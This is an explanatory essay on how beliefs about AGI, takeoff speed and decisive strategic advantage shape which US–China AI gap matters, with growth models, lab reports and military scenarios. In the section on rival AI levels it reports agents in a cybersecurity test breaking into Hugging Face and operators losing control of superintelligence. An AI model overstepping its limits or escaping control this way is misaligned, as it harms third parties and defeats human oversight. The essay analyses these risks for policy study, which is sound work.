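# How beliefs about AGI and decisive advantage determine which US–China AI gap matters

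## Two pictures of AI and the gaps they point to

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), but which one is ahead depends on what is compared. One may have the most capable AI models while the other has more firms that use AI, more factories or more customers abroad. Which of these gaps seems most important depends on what one believes AI will do to national power. Some people expect that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain a decisive and lasting hold over its rivals. Others expect that, as with electricity, every large country will get AI and the rewards will come over years of adoption to those that use it well. Analysts at JPMorganChase see this split in how the two countries spend, and describe the American and Chinese bets as "different theories of how AI competition is won".

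In a hypothetical case, country A has the best AI model in the world. Country B's best model is about six months behind, but twice as many firms use AI in B as in A. Which country is ahead depends on how one defines some terms and which of two chains of reasoning one accepts.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though some definitions set the bar much higher. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reserves the term for systems that match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and can pursue complex goals over long periods without supervision. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, uses a definition in which the AI also improves itself. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, he adds that it might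 not be obvious when AGI arrives, since each model is only somewhat better than the last.

How people define AGI affects the advice they give. RAND, an American research organisation, ran exercises in which participants recommended a US government response to the development of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the recommendations depended on how much time participants thought the government had, which depended on what each of them meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

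Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. It remains hypothetical. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, writes that it could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with more data and computing power, as many leaders of AI companies expect, and that other researchers are more sceptical. (Since September 2026 US government documents have also used "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, which is a different thing.)

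Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which supplied much of this vocabulary. According to *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading guide to the book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In policy debates, people use "fast" more loosely, for a takeoff that lasts months rather than decades.

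Bostrom says an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sytsma 2026, *Decisive Economic Advantage*). A country can be richer than its rivals and have a better army and still fall well short of this if those rivals can refuse its demands. An actor can also meet the definition without choosing to use its advantage to dominate others.

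The remaining two terms come from economics. A general-purpose technology is one that keeps improving, is useful in many industries and prompts further inventions in them. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out these features in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which counts the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer as likely cases. The last feature makes such technologies especially important for growth, because when the technology improves, research in the industries that use it also becomes more productive. Better computer chips, for instance, let car and camera makers design products that earlier chips could not have run. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) also lists the internet and the factory system, so a general-purpose technology can be a way of organising work as well as a machine.

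Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use across firms, government and countries. A laboratory can finish an invention in a day, but the invention often takes decades to spread from firm to firm. Some economists, including Sytsma, also use the word for the spread of know-how from a leading country to its rivals. The AI Diffusion Rule is a US export regulation, not diffusion in either sense.

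### The gaps people compare

Five comparisons come up most often:

- The frontier lead measures how far one country's most capable models are ahead of another's, usually in months.
- The compute gap measures the difference in computing power for training and running AI, which depends mainly on the number and quality of advanced chips.
- The adoption gap measures how many people, firms and public bodies in each country use AI, and how much of their work they do with it.
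- The manufacturing gap measures the difference in capacity to make physical goods, including the robots and automated factories through which AI can act on the physical world.
- Share of foreign markets measures how much of the rest of the world runs on each country's chips, cloud services and models.

Adoption is much harder to measure than model performance or computing power. Researchers can give two models the same test, and they can add up the performance of each country's clusters of AI chips, as Segal does. But Richard Gray and Michael Gary, in CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, found that surveys of adoption put different countries in front depending on who was surveyed and what counted as use. A populous country can also have more users in total but fewer per head. In the invented case, B may have twice as many firms using AI simply because it is a bigger country, so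 the count would be a poor measure of how readily its firms take up new tools.

The gaps also overlap. Gray and Gary note that a growing number of American companies use Chinese models, so some of the apparent American success in adoption is also Chinese success in a foreign market. The exact extent of this use is unknown. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how legal review, procurement rules and commercial caution discourage companies from disclosing it, so public records probably understate it. The paper's larger point is that leadership may come to depend on whose models and tools other people build on, as well as on who has the best model.

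### From a research lead to lasting power

The belief in a decisive advantage rests on a chain of steps. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call it the "dominance doctrine" and reconstruct it from the statements of people who hold it. In outline it runs:

1. One country is the first to build AI that can do most or all of the work of AI research.
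2. Human researchers no longer limit the pace of progress there, so the country's AI improves faster and faster and its lead grows.
3. The country uses its far superior AI to develop weapons, cyberattacks and defences that no rival can match, and to expand its industry.
4. It uses this power, or the threat of it, to stop other countries' AI programmes, and its lead becomes permanent.
5. The frontier lead at the start of the process therefore decides the contest, and other gaps count only as far as they help a country to get there first.

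The steps explain why people who hold this view care about leads of a few months. Suppose A's AI takes over research and works eight times as fast as A's human researchers did. In the six months before B reaches the same point, A makes four years of ordinary progress. B is still only six months behind by the calendar, but the difference between the two countries' models is now eight times as large.

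People who accept this chain usually also hold a belief about when AGI will arrive. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that became popular together in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. An early date makes the argument much more urgent without changing its logic. Someone who accepts every step but expects AGI in 2080 has little reason to worry about this year's models.

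The word "race" implies a finish line, and in this chain the finish line is a decisive strategic advantage, which would end the competition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that there is no such thing as a GDP race, because no level of national income ends the competition. Without such an advantage, a country that comes second can go on competing and may catch up.

### From invention to national productivity

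The belief that AI resembles electricity has its own chain:

1. Inventions spread. Rivals copy, buy or rediscover a new model before long, so no country keeps the best AI to itself.
2. The gains come from use. A model adds to a country's output only when firms, hospitals and government offices put it to work.
3. Use depends on skills, capital and factories. Firms need trained staff, new ways of working, money for equipment and a reliable supply of electricity, and a country takes years to build these up.
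4. The countries that use AI most widely and most effectively therefore gain the most wealth, and in time the most power, so diffusion counts for more than a small difference between models.

History gives the first step some support. A newsletter article that introduces Sytsma's report and shares its title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, cites Britain's monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors, both of which eroded as others learned to do the same things. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* supports the second step with more recent evidence. It reports that the most popular model on one programming tool changed nearly every month during 2025, and that Chinese models came within a few per cent of the American leaders at about a tenth of the price. It argues that once good models are cheap and plentiful, the advantage passes to whoever deploys them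 best. But this evidence is about today's models, and people who expect AI to automate research expect the pattern to break when that happens.

For the third step, a Lowy Institute article on the AI race lists what the United States would have to do to come out ahead, most of it outside AI laboratories: expand its power supply, revive manufacturing, and work out how to get companies and workers to use the technology.

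People who reason this way can still think AI is a major invention. Amadori and colleagues describe a family of views, the "replacement doctrine", whose holders expect AI to take over some or most of the tasks that people now do, or, in a few cases, nearly all of them. They reject the idea that AI will give one country military technology that lets it prevail over all the others. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage if AI spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did.

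### Which country is ahead

The two pictures give opposite answers in the invented case. Suppose 100,000 firms in A and 200,000 in B use AI, and each produced $1 million worth of goods a year before adopting it. A's better model raises a firm's output by 10 per cent, and B's by 9 per cent. A then gains $10 billion a year and B gains $18 billion. To match B through better models alone, A would need one that raised output by 18 per cent, twice the effect of B's. If AI is like electricity, B is ahead, and A would do better to get more of its firms to use the model it already has.

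If the first country to automate AI research gains a decisive advantage, A is ahead and B's extra $8 billion a year is close to irrelevant, because B's firms are using technology that A is about to surpass. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman write in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that "even a narrow lead could prove decisive" if progress leads to superintelligence, and that adoption deserves more of the money if it does not. Froman asks what would happen, if two countries reached AGI six months apart, in those six months to put the winner in a categorically different position.

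A and B are the same in both answers. The disagreement is about what happens next, so more data on models and firms would not settle it.

The other gaps matter to some degree under both beliefs. Compute is important either way, because the chips that train a new model can also run existing ones for millions of users. Manufacturing and foreign markets matter most to those who expect diffusion, who think AI will raise factory output and foreign customers will bring income and influence. Someone who expects a decisive advantage can still care about them indirectly, because sales abroad help pay for the next model and a country needs factories to build whatever weapons its AI designs.

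### Accepting one link and rejecting the next

Few people hold either belief in full. Amadori and colleagues concede that their doctrines overlap and that many experts hedge. Sullivan and Feldman treat how far AI will progress and how easily rivals can catch up as separate questions, each with a range of answers. For example, catching up might be only somewhat hard, or AI might become very powerful and still hit limits. People can also hold these beliefs with more or less confidence, and someone might think a decisive advantage is unlikely but far too serious to ignore.

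Each link can also fail separately. Someone may agree that A's research lead would grow but doubt that it would give A power over B, for instance because B has nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* makes the whole argument conditional on superintelligence undermining a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Someone else may accept that superior AI would bring military dominance but expect that dominance to be very short because B would steal or copy the model within weeks. Others may accept all the claims about AI's speed and power but deny that A would benefit. The dominance doctrine assumes that a superintelligent system's operators can keep it under control, and those who think the operators will lose control expect A's victory to be a disaster for A as well.

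The electricity chain can also break in the middle, as Sytsma's economic model of two competing blocs shows. The model assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and that its owners can deploy it reliably. Under those assumptions, a lead in deployment can reinforce itself, because wide use produces experience that improves the technology and income that pays for more hardware. The gap closes if know-how spreads to the follower fast enough. Otherwise, even a modest early lead can grow into lasting economic dominance without any sudden acceleration in AI research. Someone who finds this plausible believes in a lasting advantage and still has good reason to watch the adoption gap. In the invented case, B could be the country that pulls away, and its 200,000 firms might eventually carry it past A at the frontier as well.

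## How a small lead in AI research could grow

The first step towards a decisive advantage is AI that speeds up its own improvement. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that outdid every human at intellectual activities could design even better machines, because designing machines is one of those activities, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. As of late 2026, the leading American laboratories say that AI is already speeding up their research. It is less clear whether this faster research will produce AI that speeds up research even more. A lead of a few months matters much more if it does.

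### The research loop

Developers can improve AI by using more computing power or by writing better software, which here means everything except the hardware: training algorithms, the design of the network, the data, and the tools around a finished model. New chips and factories take a long time to build, so the fastest scenarios rely on software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, ask what would happen if the stock of chips stayed the same and AI did all the research. The loop would run like this:

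1. A company trains a model that can do everything its researchers do, from choosing questions to running experiments.
2. It runs many copies on the chips it already has. Eth and Davidson expect these copies to outnumber today's leading human researchers by orders of magnitude.
3. The copies find better algorithms, so the same chips can run a more capable model, or more copies of the old one.
4. The company puts the improved model to work on research, and the cycle begins again with more labour than before.

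The last step doesn't happen with human researchers, because a better algorithm does not increase the number of people who can look for the next one.

### A simple growth model

Two things work against the loop. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, and good ideas get harder to find once the easy ones are gone. The economist Charles Jones put both into a formula in 1995, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how recent authors have adapted it to AI. Let A be the level of software, measured by efficiency, so that when A doubles the same chips can do twice as much AI work. Let L be the amount of research labour. The growth rate of A is then

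g = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress because some of their work is duplicated. The exponent β is positive and allows for ideas getting harder to find.

When AI does the research, labour depends on software. L equals C × A, the computing power available multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it. Putting this into the formula gives

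g = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If C is constant, growth speeds up when λ/β is greater than 1. Below 1, each round of improvement takes longer than the last, and the loop gradually dies out.

For example, suppose λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, a ratio of 1.5. When software doubles, the extra labour makes research 1.68 times as fast, but harder problems slow it by a factor of 1.41. Overall, research becomes 19 per cent faster, so the next doubling takes 16 per cent less time. Progress therefore accelerates, but only gradually. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the first four together take just over three years, and the fifth takes six months.

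A much faster takeoff needs a large jump at the start. If automation raised research labour 100-fold overnight, the pace in this example would rise about 32-fold, and the first doubling would take less than two weeks. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore models the initial speed-up separately from the ratio. It also includes the distance between current software and the best possible software, because even a very fast explosion ends when software can't be improved further.

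Ord points out that the formula describes an explosion of labour more than of intelligence, because it measures how much work AI can do but not how clever it is. If AI also became cleverer, it could progress faster than the formula implies.

### Is the ratio above 1?

Economists can estimate the ratio λ/β from history. If software improved and the number of researchers grew, both at steady rates, the two forces in the formula must have cancelled out, so λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research labour.

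Eth and Davidson apply this reasoning to several areas of computing. In image recognition, for example, OpenAI found that the computing power needed to run a system of a given quality fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. From all the evidence, Eth and Davidson judge that software probably improved faster than the number of researchers grew, which puts the ratio above 1.

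This support is weaker than it may seem because the ratio depends on how fast research effort grew. If effort in image recognition doubled every 20 months, the ratio would be 1.33, but if it doubled every 12 months, the ratio would be 0.8 and the loop would die out. The growth in effort is estimated from a count of researchers, which is only a rough proxy. The later Forethought work is not an independent check because, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge, both papers draw heavily on the same estimates, which Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024.

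### Fixed compute and slow experiments

The most important objection is that research requires chips as well as labour, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips as before may spend most of their time waiting for results.

In the example above, suppose labour and experiments contribute equally to research, and the number of experiments stays the same. The exponent on labour then halves, from 0.75 to 0.375. A 100-fold increase in labour now speeds up research less than sixfold instead of 32-fold, and the ratio drops from 1.5 to 0.75, so the loop fizzles. The historical estimates may also be too high, because computing power grew along with the number of researchers, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may be due to extra experiments.

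Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also let experiments run on less compute. If software twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, the number of experiments grows along with labour and the ratio returns to 1.5. But this holds only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a constant size. If they have to test ideas on the largest models to be sure of them, and those models keep growing, the bigger experiments use up the compute saved.

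Some evidence suggests that results from small experiments do not always hold at larger scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which AI agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, with 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. However, the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

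Time is another constraint. Training a new model can take months, and a company cannot use the model until it is trained, however many researchers it has. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and proves that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if this time shrinks towards zero. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined a case in which it does. AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

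If no trip can take less than three months, the doublings settle at four a year, or 16-fold annual growth. That is very fast, but growth stops accelerating. Ord's result does allow growth to keep accelerating even if every trip takes the same time, provided each trip brings a bigger improvement than the one before. Long training runs therefore rule out the most extreme scenario but still allow takeoffs fast enough to worry a rival.

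### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has published the most detail about its own research. In May 2026 its AI, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase. In the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

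AI is strongest where someone else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a piece of code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 the best model made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models what they would have done next. Its best model suggested something better than what the researcher did 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Another model judged the answers, and the test included only cases in which the researcher had chosen poorly, so the results do not show that AI has better judgement than researchers in general. Still, models seem to be getting better at judgement,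 which is the part of the research loop that people have kept for themselves.

Other insiders describe the same trend. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since around the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

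All of this evidence comes from companies and their employees, who have commercial reasons to say that their products are powerful. The best outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and had deep access to the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (the uncertainty range is roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

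Outsiders cannot fully check these findings. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Doubling the rate of AI progress probably requires far more than doubling research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's figure to estimate the increase in labour required. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute, so if AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding algorithms, labour must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to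 about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold from the company's internal models.

The estimate is rough. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. If the estimate is about right, AI has already multiplied researchers' effective labour many times over, but overall progress has only doubled, which supports both sides of the argument over compute.

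One year of faster progress cannot show whether the loop sustains itself, because a company might get a single large boost from new tools and then continue at the higher speed without speeding up further. Cotra thinks further acceleration is the reasonable default, and calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic thinks it is possible but unlikely that its trends will flatten, either because models never acquire good research judgement or because the world runs short of chips and energy.

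### A six-month lead in numbers

Amadori and colleagues describe a lead that grows in capability, but not necessarily in time. As in the example of countries A and B, a follower with equal computing power stays six months behind. The gap in time grows only if the leader has some further advantage, such as more chips, and it shrinks if the follower can copy the leader's discoveries.

If capability multiplies by G each year, a country that is m months ahead has G^(m/12) times the capability of its rival:

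| Growth in capability per year | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 10-fold | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 100-fold | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 10,000-fold | 10 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

"Capability" here means effective computing power, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If one country's algorithms are 1.7 times as efficient as its rival's, the rival needs 1.7 times as many chips to get the same results, which is expensive but quite possible for a large country. If the lead grew to 10 times, the rival would need 10 times as many chips.

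When the pace of progress doubles, each year brings as much progress as two years did before, so the annual growth multiple is squared. If capability used to grow 10-fold a year, it now grows 100-fold, and a six-month lead gives the leader 10 times the follower's capability, up from 3.2 times. METR's finding therefore matters for competition between the US and China even if their laboratories stay the same number of months apart.

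Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI can complete by itself used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. At the new rate, a model from six months later could handle tasks 2.8 times as long, compared with 1.8 times at the old rate.

### The six-week delay at Anthropic

On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic delayed it to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and to protect the model better against theft.

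*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In calendar time, six weeks is about 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gets a very different result when it models the research loop instead of counting calendar time. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff and existing models can keep looking for better algorithms, and the next training run can use whatever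 they find.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) also suggests a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. This would slow the loop itself, since the wait would recur with each new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock 2026) finds, using the AI Futures Project's model, that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay it by 37 days if it applied throughout takeoff. The delays would be longer if research stopped during each wait, but it would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

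These figures all come from one model of a takeoff that nobody has yet observed, so the exact numbers of days deserve little trust, but the reasoning behind them is sounder. A research lead consists of accumulated algorithms, computing power and the AI already doing research, so a country loses little of it when one training run starts late. A rival that starts a run six weeks early therefore does not necessarily gain six weeks.

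### How fast takeoff would have to be

A lead of months matters a great deal only if takeoff lasts about as long as the lead. If takeoff lasts six months, a country that is six months ahead finishes as its rival begins. If it lasts ten years at a steady pace, the rival is 95 per cent of the way through when the leader finishes. If progress accelerates, the last months count for more. In the earlier example with a ratio of 1.5, a six-month lead at first puts the leader's software at about 1.4 times the rival's level. The multiple rises to two after software has doubled four times, and to more than four after eight doublings, nearly five years in.

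Capability would have to grow roughly 100-fold a year or faster, for at least as long as the lead lasts, before a six-month lead meant much more than extra sales, though there is no exact threshold. At 3-fold or 10-fold growth a year, a rival six months behind can sell cheaper models, buy more chips or wait, and customers who want the best model will pay the leader until the next release. At 100-fold growth, the rival has a tenth of the leader's capability, a gap it could hardly close with more chips. With a three-month lead, the same tenfold gap would require 10,000-fold growth a year.

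Public evidence from 2026 does not yet show growth that fast. The length of tasks that AI can do grows about eightfold a year, well short of the threshold, although task length is only a rough stand-in for capability. But growth would not have to speed up much to reach it. If the pace doubled again, a six-month lead would give an 8-fold advantage on this measure instead of a 2.8-fold one, and after another doubling the advantage would be 64-fold. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of mere months could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, but the arithmetic does not support that claim without one.

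## Whether better AI would give decisive power over rivals

A country whose AI is far ahead still has to turn that lead into power that other countries cannot resist. It could break into their computers, build weapons they cannot stop, destroy their nuclear forces before they can retaliate, or outgrow them economically. The AI would need different abilities for each route, and most routes also need machines, factories and trained people.

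### The case for dominance

The best-known argument that better AI would give decisive power is in Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the coalition that fought Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with roughly as many troops and tanks beat it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the lopsided result to the coalition's military technology, such as guided bombs and better sensors, which was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. He thinks a lead of one to three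 years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

These numbers depend heavily on how fast technology advances. If a century of progress takes ten years, weapons improve ten times as fast as usual, and a lead of two or three years is indeed worth 20 or 30 years of progress at the usual rate. A six-month lead is worth only five years. Technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times as fast as usual for a six-month lead to give an advantage like the one in the Gulf War. The comparison also leaves out that the ground offensive followed about five months of deployment and more than five weeks of bombing, and that Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

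RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd are more tentative. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Senate subcommittee testimony based on their joint paper, Mitre (2025) lists five things AGI might do: produce a decisive "wonder weapon", shift the global balance of power, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, act as an independent agent outside human control, and make the world less stable as countries compete to build it. A wonder weapon would favour whoever invented it. On the balance of power, though, Mitre thinks the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it. A country that reached AGI second but made better military use of it could then become more powerful than the country that got there first.

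### One step ahead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that whether superintelligence gives a country decisive power depends on how good its rival's AI is. A country with superintelligence might well overwhelm one with today's AI, but by then its main rival will have much better AI than today's. If AI advances through numbered levels of capability, a decisive advantage may require a large gap, such as level 30 against level 15. People who want to race seem to assume instead that at some level AI gives a decisive advantage even over a rival one level below.

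A rival whose AI is a few months behind the leader's can still use it to defend itself. The rival can look for flaws in its own software, find better ways to hide its submarines and design its own drones.

A very fast takeoff weakens this objection, since a rival six months behind could then be many levels behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country has the advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) cites evidence that AI systems already break rules knowingly, including a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates of racing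 suppose, though not impossible.

### Cyberattack

Cyberattack needs less hardware than any other route to decisive power. Mitre imagines an AI laboratory that can produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human ones. If they found enough flaws in an enemy's networks, the laboratory's government could attempt what Mitre calls a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the enemy unable to respond with a cyberattack of its own. Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hacking alone might shut down the armed forces of a country without superintelligence.

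The AI would have to find flaws in a rival's networks, break in and stay hidden until it could disable enough of them at once. Software can do much of this, so that part could go about as fast as the AI runs. Nuclear forces are harder to reach because governments keep many of their control systems physically separate from outside networks. James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), expects governments to separate them more strictly as the threat grows. An attacker would then need a person or a tampered part on the inside, which would take longer.

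Fearon points out that the attacker must also follow up quickly, by bombing the enemy or overthrowing its government, because an enemy whose communications fail will eventually repair them. Malware that physically breaks weapons, as the Stuxnet worm broke Iran's uranium centrifuges, would do longer-lasting harm, but the victim could still replace the weapons.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars that involved leading cyber powers, which suggests that all this is difficult. But that record covers only human hackers, so it is weak evidence about superhuman ones. Fearon's point about repairs holds however good the hackers are. He accepts that a country able to disable its enemy's command systems and remove every intruder from its own would be much stronger in a conventional war, at least for a while. A cyberattack therefore makes more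 sense as the start of a military campaign than as a substitute for one.

### New weapons

Aschenbrenner also expects drone swarms, robot armies and new weapons of mass destruction. AI could design these quickly, but people would then have to build and test prototypes, set up production, train forces and deploy the weapons. Fearon observes that even a brilliant plan for drone swarms depends on factories and on thousands of small decisions within the armed forces, where people disagree and information is scattered.

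Nobody knows how long this would take with superintelligent help. As a rough baseline, Sytsma cites estimates that building a chip factory today takes 2.5 to 6.5 years and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years. Robots might cut these times greatly, and existing factories could switch to making weapons sooner, but a lead of a few months could easily end before the weapons were ready.

Biological weapons are a partial exception, since a pathogen that spreads by itself needs no large factory. Aschenbrenner suggests that a pathogen might target particular ethnic groups and so spare the attacker's own population. Fearon thinks human genetic variation and the complexity of immune systems would make this hard, though he does not rule it out. Such a weapon would also leave the victim's missiles intact.

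The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied electricity as a precedent and found that it changed warfare broadly but slowly, favouring armed forces that could draw on a strong electrical industry. Electric motors drove submarines underwater, and armies came to rely on telephones and radio. Electricity also made the factories that supplied shells, vehicles and aircraft more productive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise Ding and Dafoe's view as being that a country is unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance, because military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. The comparison is weakened by the fact that AI, unlike electricity, might work out its own uses. If AI does the engineering, some of the delay disappears, though production and training still take time.

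The early years of nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because only the United States had them from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. In those four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The United States responded to the blockade with an airlift.

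The American nuclear monopoly brought so little partly because the arsenal was small. In the middle of 1948 the United States had only about 50 bombs and few aircraft able to carry them, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of western Europe. American leaders also had little wish to start another world war. A believer in decisive advantage can fairly say that superintelligence would improve the bombers as well as the bombs, and that a more ruthless government might have gained more from the same monopoly. Still, the United States could not stop its main rival from building the bomb, despite a four-year lead in the most destructive weapon ever built.

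### Disabling a nuclear deterrent

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to the other routes, because a country that can destroy a few of its attacker's cities can refuse most demands, even if it is otherwise weak. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads, but this has given it no noticeable power to make North Korea stop developing nuclear weapons.

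To overcome a deterrent, AI would have to help its owner either destroy nearly all of the enemy's weapons before launch or intercept nearly all of them afterwards. Aschenbrenner thinks both would be possible because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip in and sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

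Fearon doubts that any leader could be confident in such a plan, because thousands of steps would have to go right and no one could rehearse them together. Suppose the enemy has 200 launchers spread among silos, trucks, aircraft and submarines, and the attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attack has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 per cent per launcher, the chance of destroying them all rises to 82 per cent.

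Missile defence would improve the attacker's odds. If each surviving launcher fires one missile and the defence stops 95 per cent of them, the 99 per cent attack leaves roughly a one-in-ten chance that a missile gets through. That is still a terrible risk, but far smaller than any nuclear power would face today in attacking a well-armed rival. The launchers' chances of surviving would not be independent, because a single flaw in a shared communications system could disable many at once, and a single mistake about where the submarines are could leave many intact.

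The enemy would take countermeasures while its rival built all this. It could add decoys and launchers, keep bombers in the air, or use missiles that change course unpredictably. Fearon also suggests smuggling small nuclear devices into the other country, and passes on a colleague's idea of putting missile submarines in large lakes, such as Baikal and Superior, where anti-submarine forces could not reach them. Many of these measures do not require AGI, but some would take years, and a country surprised by a very fast takeoff might not have that long.

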